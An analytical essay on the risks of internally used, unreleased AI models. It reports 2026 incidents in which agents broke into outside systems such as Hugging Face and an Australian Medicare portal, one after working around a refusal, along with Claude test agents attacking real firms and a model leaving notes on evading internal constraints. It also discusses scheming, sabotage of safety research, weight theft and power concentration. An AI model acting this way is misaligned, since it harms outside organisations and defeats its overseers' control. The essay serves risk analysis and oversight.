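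A company's insiders include contractors as well as employees. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes eleven months, ending in April 2026, when filters meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons were not running on contractors' conversations. A question about who uses a company's models should therefore include contractors, who may be numerous and may work under different safeguards from the public.

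There is least public information about what the models can reach. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during tests, members of the US Congress led by Representative Greg Casar asked for details. In a follow-up letter published by Casar's office, they complained that the company had not fully answered which internal systems a compromised model could reach. Anthropic has given a general account, saying for example that Mythos Preview could not manage access controls. But someone estimating the damage a model could do would want to know specifically what code it can change, which training runs it can start, and whether it can access the weights.

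### When "withheld" changes

A decision to withhold a model applies to a particular version at a particular time. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it said it eventually wanted users to be able to deploy "Mythos-class models at scale", and that it would first refine new safeguards on its less powerful Opus models. By June it had released a new Mythos-class model in two forms, Fable 5 for general use with the added safeguards and Mythos 5 without them. In September it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which it said had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released.

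Anthropic broke no promise, because Mythos Preview itself stayed withheld throughout. But someone who heard in April that the company "would not release" such a model, and concluded that the public would never have one, would have been wrong within about two months. Because of the safeguards, customers of Fable 5 did not get the hacking skills that had led Anthropic to hold Mythos Preview back. For estimating risk, it is more useful to make the narrower claim that Anthropic would not yet release this version without these safeguards.

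A company can also change a model's status internally without announcing it. Transformer reports that OpenAI withdrew an unreleased model, known for its mathematical ability, after it posted its test results online despite an instruction to keep them private. According to an OpenAI safety researcher, the company then improved the safeguards and resumed using the model internally. A reader who knew only of the withdrawal would have wrongly removed the model from the estimate. GPT-6.1 Astra could follow either path, since keeping a base model for further training allows OpenAI to build a later version for staff, customers or both.

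### How far to trust the answers

Nearly all of this information comes from the developers, who decide what to measure and when to publish it. Their admissions are more credible than claims that would help to sell a product. Anthropic, for example, made unflattering disclosures about Model 2, the unmonitored contractor conversations and its doubts about its own tests, and OpenAI warned that its measurements of agent use do not by themselves measure research progress. Staff impressions are weaker evidence. In March 2026, as The Decoder reports, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic employees was that Mythos Preview had multiplied their output by four, but Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat lower.

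Some of the answers are missing from the public documents on purpose. Anthropic says it redacts passages that could help someone misuse a model, and commercially sensitive ones when it judges that publishing them would not bring enough public benefit. Its technical employees and some outside reviewers can read the full text, and it asks those reviewers to comment on the redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a version of the February report that included five passages missing from the public one. Such a review is the best available check on whether a redaction hides something important, but it covers only the parts the reviewer examined.

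The information is also old by the time it appears. Anthropic published its August report on the 14th, a month after the cut-off for the events it covers. Transformer calculated that OpenAI took at least ten weeks to tell the public about the model that had posted its results online, and that the company had meanwhile celebrated the model's achievements in mathematics. Anthropic issues a risk report every three to six months, so a new model could go into heavy internal use and become the company's main research tool before the next report mentions it. When Mills wrote in November about employees' fears over unreleased models, the evidence in the August report was more than four months old.

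## Trace how internal use can harm people outside

A model used only inside a company may still harm people who have never dealt with the company. This could happen in five ways. An agent can act on outside systems. Someone can steal or leak the weights. Staff or contractors can misuse a version with fewer restrictions than the public one. A model can tamper with safety research or with its successors. A few people can gain power from capabilities that nobody else has. Agents broke into outside systems several times in 2026, but the danger of concentrated power is still theoretical.

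It also matters whether something goes wrong in training, testing or everyday internal use. The break-ins of 2026 came mostly from testing, where evaluators often switch off the usual safeguards. They are therefore strong evidence that a model can do harm before release, but weaker evidence about everyday use.

### An agent acts on outside systems

Harm to people outside the developer can begin with an ordinary assignment. The developer gives an agent a goal and some tools, the agent gets stuck, and it finds that someone else's system could help. Nobody has to intend harm, and the system's owner usually doesn't know the model exists.

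The largest known case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it began in May, when agents in training found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, although OpenAI had not enabled either for many of their tasks. Some of these agents ran on research models that OpenAI never meant to release. In July the company tested one of these models, which it calls Internal Model 1, on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and the agents assigned to those tasks rarely gave up. They began pooling their efforts and looking for solutions on other companies' systems.

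Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, then reported on what the agents did in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, took part as a METR contractor. Their main figures, as given in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), are that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly over six days.

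The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the hidden answer, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the test would also check how they had found it. OpenAI says its version of the test made no such check.

Hugging Face and its users were the main victims. The company's first statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials (the passwords and keys that its services use). The company had found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts. OpenAI's later account adds that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform. Some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*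 (2026) names a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, among the other parties affected. OpenAI's earlier disclosure (2026) said the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

Internal Model 1 drove most of the attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was by then selling to the public, also took part. Both ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. A model can therefore be much safer in its public version than inside the company, which weakens the argument that release is the dangerous step.

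The episode prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins during tests that it ran with Irregular, an outside firm. Each test asked a Claude model to find a secret on a fictional company's network. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected, and each model ended up attacking a real organisation:

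- Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the fictional company's name. In four runs it extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data.
- Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used.
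- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had reason to think the real systems were part of the exercise. That explains much of their behaviour, but Opus 4.7 kept going in all four runs after eventually recognising that its target was real. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet and then persuaded itself otherwise. Only the research model stopped once it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic finds this encouraging because that model was the newest, but warns that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish a trend.

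The figure of 141,006 that Mowshowitz cites against Anthropic also needs correcting. It is the number of test runs the company reviewed because Claude could have obtained internet access. Six of them led to a break-in.

In the Australian case, the agent had no instructions to break into anything. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the safeguards typical of public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The portal had first refused the agent some information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate statistics and internal file names,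 and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records.

Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", but the government still had to set up a taskforce and begin a forensic investigation. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but told the government only on 10 September, in an email to an address for security tips from the public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October.

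Agents can also be a nuisance without breaking into any system. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers found that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

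Developers can block this path by isolating agents from the internet and from one another, telling them which systems are off limits, and rewarding them for stopping when a task is impossible. They can also monitor the agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this incident. Alerts also help only if staff act on them. Axios reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

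### What incidents during tests show

Defenders of the developers can fairly object to applying the number of break-ins per test to everyday use, such as an engineer asking a model to tidy up some code. These were mostly hacking tests, in which evaluators had told the models to break into something and had switched off the safeguards that would normally interfere, in order to measure the models' full abilities.

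A developer that promises not to release a dangerous model has to find out whether its models are dangerous, which means running them with safeguards off. Those tests can themselves harm people outside the company. Anyone who estimates a low risk because of the promise therefore has to count the risk of testing, even if the developer never uses the model for anything else.

The Medicare case is better evidence about everyday use. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it, too, happened during testing, but researching public spending is ordinary work that an analyst might give to an agent. The agent met a refusal and worked around it. One case is little evidence of how often this happens, and OpenAI found it in a review of what Information Age describes as billions of training and testing runs. But the case does show that agents can attack systems without being told to hack.

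None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. The agents took credentials, some private data and some government statistics, and created a lot of work for several organisations. The incidents show the early steps of the path, in which an agent leaves its assigned environment and gets into someone else's system. A catastrophe would require a much more capable agent, a far more important target such as a power grid, and a failure by everyone involved to stop it in time.

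### Someone steals or leaks the weights

A foreign intelligence service might break into the developer's computers and copy the weights of a withheld model, or an employee might leak them. Whoever obtained the weights could run the model on other computers, without the developer's filters and monitoring, and could retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Withholding the model would then not protect people from whoever had the weights, or from anyone they shared them with.

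A capable agent could also copy itself out of the company's systems. Transformer describes the worry that an escaped model might move its weights to an outside server, along with research code and the software used to train it. Anthropic says that none of its models tried to do this in the three break-ins.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported that anyone had taken a model's weights in any of the 2026 incidents. The agents came closest in July, when, by OpenAI's account, they gained full control of a cluster of the company's own research computers. The cluster supported the machines on which agents carry out their tasks, so controlling it did not necessarily give them access to the weights. The incident still shows that a withheld model can become an intruder inside its developer's network, where a security team might be watching mainly for people. OpenAI quarantined Internal Model 1's weights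 afterwards.

Withholding a model reduces the number of places from which someone could steal the weights, because a model on sale may run in many data centres, some owned by other companies. But it also makes each copy more valuable to a thief. Someone who wants the abilities of a model on the market can pay for them, whereas a rival or a hostile government can get those of a withheld model only by stealing it or building its equal.

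Encrypting the weights, strictly limiting who can access them, and limiting how much data can leave the network would make theft harder. Deleting the weights would end the risk but also destroy an expensive model. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted Internal Model 1 and cut off researchers' access to it, which lowers the risk of theft while keeping the model.

### Staff or contractors misuse a less restricted version

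An insider can do harm without stealing a model's weights, by asking the model for help with a cyberattack or a weapon. If the insider's version lacks the safeguards used in public versions, the model may well comply. Transformer also raises the possibility that a malicious insider could turn a well-behaved model against its developer.

Anthropic first deployed models with filters that block help with biological weapons in May 2025. Until April 2026, those filters did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers for use in training. The Next Web, citing Anthropic's August risk report, reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors had no screening that could have stopped the small-scale weapon-makers the filters were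 meant for. The lapse had also switched off logging, so the conversations never went through any review process.

Once Anthropic found the gap, it had a Claude model search everything the contractors had typed for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from people Anthropic had asked to try to provoke dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 chosen at random from the deliberate attempts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the lapse increased real-world risk.

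This is reassuring but not conclusive. People read 92 transcripts out of 133 million exchanges and relied on a model to decide which ones deserved attention. A careful person could have spread dangerous questions over several conversations so that each one looked innocent. Anthropic says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

The lapse also undermines the assumption that the insiders were a few thousand employees, which made Anthropic's February risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons look reasonable. They included some 50,000 contractors too. Anthropic admits that its February report ignored the feedback platforms, and has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low.

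In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors obtained a key that let them use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks those models included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from the public, and the contractors used it without authorisation and without the biological filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained the problem within 90 minutes. It said the contractors had taken no weights and reached no customer data.

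To block this path, a developer can screen everyone with access, including contractors, give each person only the model version their job requires, and keep filters and logs on unless someone has a specific reason to turn them off. These measures are ordinary for any business that keeps dangerous materials, and they would have prevented most of what went wrong here.

### A model tampers with safety research or its successors

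A withheld model can affect the public through what it helps to make. Transformer notes that Claude was already writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code by June 2026. Suppose a model has aims its developer would object to, and it works on the experiments that check whether new models are safe. It could adjust some numbers, leave out an inconvenient result or steer researchers towards a dead end. The researchers would then approve a successor they should have rejected, which might go on sale or take over more of the research.

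Stix and colleagues describe a system as scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals. They worry that a company might unknowingly use such a system for AI research, and that it would gain access to more and more resources as its responsibilities grew. According to Transformer, a less sinister scenario is more likely. A model that tries too hard to complete its instructions might decide that it has to avoid being corrected, and weaken its supervision one small step at a time.

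Nobody has shown that a model has sabotaged its developer's safety research. The most suggestive evidence is a Reuters report, relayed by Transformer, that an internal OpenAI model left notes explaining how agents could get around the company's internal constraints. The notes reportedly appeared to be for future versions of the model, but they may have been for its own use, since agents often leave notes as a form of memory.

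A model can also pick up bad habits in training without any scheming. OpenAI looked back at a training run that contributed to Internal Model 1 and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their environment. The training reinforced this behaviour, which the company hadn't noticed at the time, and this may have made the model more likely to do the same in its July tests.

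Models already help judge their own safety. The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft of the August risk report had left out or misrepresented anything. After 24 minutes, the model found the section it reviewed largely faithful but called one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also pointed out that some safety tests had leaked into the training data, which can make a model look safer than it is because it has effectively seen the questions beforehand. The review was more critical than one would expect from a model trying to protect itself or its successors. However, a model trying to earn trust would also have a reason to make some criticisms, so one review can't settle whether the model is trustworthy.

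The most direct defence is for people to check the work. Separate teams can repeat the most important safety experiments, and an older model that the developer understands better can check the newer model's code for tampering. Stix and colleagues want companies to test for scheming before internal use begins. These tests help catch a model that schemes clumsily, but a competent schemer would try to pass them. Human review also takes time, and the more code the models write, the more tempting it is to skip it.

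### A small group gains power from capabilities nobody else has

In the scenario that Stix and colleagues find most worrying for society at large, the model does exactly what its owners want. A company uses its best model to speed up AI research, and each better model that results speeds up the research further. As its lead grows, the company sells less of its strongest technology. The few people who control these systems then accumulate economic and political power that nobody outside can see or limit. Stix and colleagues argue that this could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly.

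No incident so far resembles this, so the case for it depends on whether a company could get far enough ahead and keep quiet for long enough. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, citing Axios, reports that an unreleased Claude model helped one of Anthropic's mathematicians to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If the proof holds up, the model has helped solve a problem that generations of mathematicians could not. But a mathematical proof gives no one power over others. Hacking ability would be more useful to a group that wanted power, but Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with more than 40 organisations so that they could repair their software.

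The leads seen so far also look short. Anthropic's Model 2 was perhaps a month ahead of the company's other models on a broad index of abilities, and Logan Graham expected other companies to match Mythos Preview within six to 18 months. Secrecy is hard to maintain too, since more than two dozen people told Mills about the internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. A group that wanted to seize power would need many engineers to cooperate, or at least to stay silent.

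Automation could remove that last obstacle. If models do most of a company's technical work, its leaders need fewer people who might object or talk to a journalist. A lead of a few months could also be worth much more if research moved many times faster than it does now. I therefore think this path is improbable with the models of 2026 and becomes more plausible as automated research advances.

Withholding a model makes this path easier, because release is one way capabilities spread. The remedies have to come from outside the group that holds the model. Stix and colleagues propose that companies share information about their internal systems' capabilities and safeguards with selected government agencies, possibly in return for access to energy and help with security. They also propose a board to oversee decisions about internal use. Sharing information with a government would not help if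 the government were part of the group. Stix and colleagues accept that many of their concerns would remain if companies merged with state projects.

### The reply that internal use is small and watched

Someone who trusts the developers can accept all of this and still answer that insiders are few and that the company knows who they are and can watch them. This is a strong reply to concerns about misuse by the public. A company that sells a model gives access to a huge number of strangers, some of whom will want malware or help with a weapon. Withholding the model shuts them all out. The remaining users have contracts and company accounts, and their employer can cut them off without affecting customers. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found signs of the break-ins, which would be a much harder decision to make about a product.

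Withholding Internal Model 1 also gives defenders time to fix weaknesses before most attackers have the tools to exploit them. But OpenAI expects other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach comparable abilities soon.

Companies have been slow to detect harm caused by their internal use of models. In July, OpenAI was monitoring many of its major training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests that led to the break-in. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. OpenAI took about eight weeks to record the Medicare breach. Anthropic's break-ins began in April, but the company found them only in late July, and the two victims it reached had noticed nothing. Developers can fix these monitoring failures, and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which models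 at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

The reply works best against misuse by staff and contractors, provided that the company counts all of them and keeps its logs running. It also reduces the risk of theft somewhat, because fewer people can reach the weights. It does less about agents that act on outside systems. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face without any human user asking them to, so that risk depends mainly on which systems the agents can reach and how quickly someone stops them, rather than on the number of employees.

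The reply is weakest against tampering and concentrated power. If a model is altering safety research, the people watching it may be using tools it helped to write. And having few users offers no protection when those users might abuse the model and the staff who monitor it work for them.

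## Work out how far internal use speeds up AI research

A withheld model can also help its developer build the next dangerous model sooner. Suppose a company trains a model, decides not to release it, and uses it to write training code and run experiments. With its help, the company finishes a stronger model in eight months instead of twelve. It withholds that one too and uses it to build a third, which takes six months. The company has released nothing, but after fourteen months it has a model that would otherwise have taken two years.

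The extreme version of this loop is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that the company has not reached that point and may never, but that it could come sooner than most institutions expect. The loop matters well before then, as in the example above, where people could still be choosing every experiment.

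An analyst who extrapolates from the models on sale will start from the wrong model and, if internal use is speeding up research, assume the wrong pace. The time available for safety work may also shrink. A faster pace does no harm if models speed up safety research equally, but some safeguards can't go faster, such as watching how a model behaves over a year of use or passing a law. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. For research driven by AI, the share was about 12%. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less computing power than training does, so these figures don't measure its whole safety effort.

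Rivals are the other complication, because one company's promise not to release a model doesn't bind them. If internal use puts one developer ahead, the others have a reason to hurry, and one of them may sell the kind of model the leader held back. Stix and colleagues instead fear that the lead will keep growing. Either way, the leader's decision not to release its model doesn't remove the risk.

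### The speed-up formula

How much faster research gets depends on how much of it AI takes over and how quickly it does that part:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original research time spent on work that AI now does, and s is how many times faster AI does that work. This is Amdahl's law.

If a project used to last 100 days, and AI takes over 80 days of the work (p = 0.8) and does it ten times faster (s = 10), those 80 days become 8. The other 20 days don't change, so the project lasts 28 days and the speed-up is 100/28, or about 3.6. Making the AI even faster helps only a little, because an instantaneous AI would still leave 20 days of human work, for a speed-up of 5.

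| Share of research time AI takes over (p) | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Most it could be, however fast the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 20 |

To double the pace of research, AI has to take over work that now fills at least half of researchers' time. Half is enough only if AI does that work instantly. An AI ten times faster than people would have to take over about 56%.

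The last column rises slowly at first and then very steeply. When people still do a quarter of the work, their share limits the overall speed-up. Once they do almost none of it, the overall speed-up approaches that of the AI. Modest gains today are therefore weak evidence against very large gains later.

The formula leaves out some things that slow research down. If people need ten extra days to check the AI's output, the 28-day project takes 38 days and the speed-up falls to 2.6. At Anthropic, human review of code became a bottleneck once models were writing so much of it. Waiting for computers also limits the speed-up. If researchers spent half of the original 100 days waiting for experiments to finish, and AI took over 80% of the rest at ten times the speed, the project would take 64 days, a speed-up of only 1.6. The formula also leaves out a benefit of AI because it treats the project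 as fixed. A company can run many agents in parallel and try ideas it would never have had the staff to test.

### A share of code is not a share of research time

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This is the most quoted figure about AI's role in building AI. Anthropic counts lines merged into production that it can attribute to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because its tracking has gaps and other software wrote some of the remaining lines.

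Estimates of the share of code written by AI vary with the definition used. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Seven months later, news articles reported him as saying that Anthropic had reached 90%, but Redwood Research doubted this in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*

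Even if AI measurably writes 80% of the code, p in the formula isn't 0.8, because researchers do much more than write code. They also decide what to try, wait for runs, interpret results and argue about them. If writing code took 30 of the 100 days and AI now writes 80% of it, AI has taken over 24 days of work, so the speed-up can't exceed a factor of 1.32. In practice it would be lower, since somebody still has to tell the model what to write and check the result.

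Counting output has the same weakness. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Some of the code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because it would not have assigned anyone to do it.

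The March 2026 staff poll, whose median estimate was a fourfold gain, is a more relevant measure. Anthropic asked about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which excludes work like the 800 fixes. But respondents had to guess how long they would have taken without AI, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers can overestimate such gains. If the median estimate were accurate, AI would have taken over at least three-quarters of these people's working time.

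### Which research work the models can take over

Anthropic's tests suggest that s can be very high for narrow tasks. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training, but the comparison between models is more informative.

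In a harder test, agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The goal was to close the gap between how well the weak supervisor did alone and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% over 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. A problem with a clear score also suits agents better than most research does.

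The hardest part of research to hand over to AI models is deciding what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, acting as judge and able to see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But in another 127 moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

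So the models can do a growing share of the execution, while people keep much of the judgement. That alone could produce a large speed-up if judgement takes up little of the working day. A high s on a benchmark is therefore almost no evidence about p, the number that currently limits the pace.

### What it means for Claude to "lead" research

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure closer to p, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working without any person). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at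 AL3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much they used AI, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of AI involvement. Anthropic is therefore relying on its own models to judge how important they are. The bias could run in either direction, and outsiders can't repeat the exercise without the records.

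Claude could have sped up research by at most 1.35 times if it had taken over exactly 26% of research time and saved none elsewhere, but neither condition holds. Tasks differ in length, so 26% of the work in the index need not be 26% of the hours, and a person still spends time supervising the tasks that Claude leads. Claude also saves time on tasks where it only collaborates. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude makes the 26% it leads ten times faster, another 64% one and a half times faster, and the last 10% no faster. A 100-day project would then take 2.6 + 42.7 + 10 days, or about 55, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nearly half of the time saved would come from tasks Claude doesn't lead.

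The pace may also have changed less than the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months suggests. If many tasks were already just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement would have brought them all to that level at about the same time. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary called the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. It is clearer evidence than a share of code, but it measures who does the work, not how long the work takes.

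OpenAI's milestone from the same month has a similar limitation. The company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can work under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. The milestone describes how long a task the system can handle, but not what share of OpenAI's research consists of such tasks.

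### Is research actually moving faster?

In August 2026, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not believe it was twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). SiliconANGLE adds that Anthropic was less confident of this than before. Anthropic's safety framework treats automated research as a more serious risk once AI has doubled the pace of progress from before AI began to help.

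The overall speed-up can be less than twofold even when each engineer produces eight times as much code and staff report a fourfold gain. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, the staff were describing their own output, and the company still has to wait for computers, reviewers and decisions. Anthropic has commercial reasons to favour both high and low estimates, because rapid progress impresses investors but crossing the threshold would bring obligations.

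Some outside evidence points to acceleration. Anthropic cites METR's measurements, which show that the length of software task models can complete reliably has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. But this trend covers the whole industry, and developers have also been spending far more on computing, so it doesn't show that AI's own contribution caused the acceleration.

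*Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about Mythos Preview, uses a score that combines many benchmarks. By that score, Anthropic appeared to have made half a year's normal progress in two months, and the post raises the possibility that a faster trend had begun. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic placed Mythos several months ahead of the trend but did not think AI assistance had produced the jump. Anthropic's later Model 2 had a small lead on the company's version of the score, which makes Mythos Preview look more like a single large step than the start of a faster trend.

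Mowshowitz finds it hard to believe that AI has contributed as little as the nearly straight line implies. He considers whether progress is getting harder, so that some acceleration is needed just to stay on trend, but calls this explanation a stretch. If it is right, we can't tell from the graph how much the models are contributing, because it doesn't show how much progress would have slowed without them.

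A more direct indicator is CoBench, the internal test on which Model 2 scored 62.8%. In this test, a model has to find the root causes of problems that Anthropic staff have solved in the past. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. It thinks a score of about 85% would indicate that a model could fully substitute for its research staff. Model 2 is about 22 points short of that, but finding the cause of a known problem is only part of a researcher's job, and nobody has checked whether 85% is the right threshold.

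### METR's review of the "very low" rating

Anthropic's February rating of the risk from automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The main question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR found that the survey could not support the rating. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero. Staff could also tell from the survey's title and wording that it was meant to help rule the capability in or out, and the survey described abilities "we don't expect to see".

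Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been forecasting something easier or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but noted that following up only on the worrying answers can bias a survey. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic still counted this person among those who thought the model fell short.

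Anthropic reasoned that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. In its most important criticism, METR replied that AI could still speed up progress enormously by taking over all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people kept control of the overall direction. Under the formula, if choosing the direction takes 5% of the time, automating the rest could make research up to 20 times faster.

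Even so, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. The second reason can't apply to a withheld model, because outsiders can't find out what it can do.

The review also shows how quickly such assurances become outdated. METR published it on 8 May 2026, and it covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using the stronger Mythos Preview widely for about ten weeks. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though Anthropic requested no redactions.

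### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A company could double its research pace once and then see the gain fade, or each gain could make the next one easier. Experts disagree about which is more likely. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which records the conclusions of a July 2025 workshop, describes two main views. Some observers think AI's growing role in research leads towards full automation and rapid acceleration, while others see it as an ordinary extension of the software tools researchers already use.

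Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* examines the case in which AI can do all the research. Each improvement in software, such as a better training method, could then speed up the next without more chips. Forethought expects that soon after reaching that point, a developer could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, and it uses an economic model to assess whether progress would keep accelerating.

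In a simplified model, whether internal use keeps speeding up research depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose the number of chips is fixed, so doubling software efficiency lets the company run twice as many automated researchers. Let k be the factor by which the total research effort so far must grow to double efficiency again. Each doubling then takes k/2 times as long as the one before. If k is 2, the doublings come at a steady rate. If k is 4 and the first doubling takes a year, the next takes two years and the one after that four, so progress slows. If k is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 9 and the one after that just under 7, and the doublings keep getting shorter until progress reaches some physical limit.

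The value of k is uncertain, and adding researchers doesn't help much if they all need the same computers for experiments. An older talk, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, lists diminishing returns, expensive experiments and the need to train each new model from scratch as possible bottlenecks. The speaker thought none of these was decisive, and that software progress might become something like ten times faster once AI could do all the research. Dangerous new capabilities could emerge in the same period, just as existing safety techniques stopped working.

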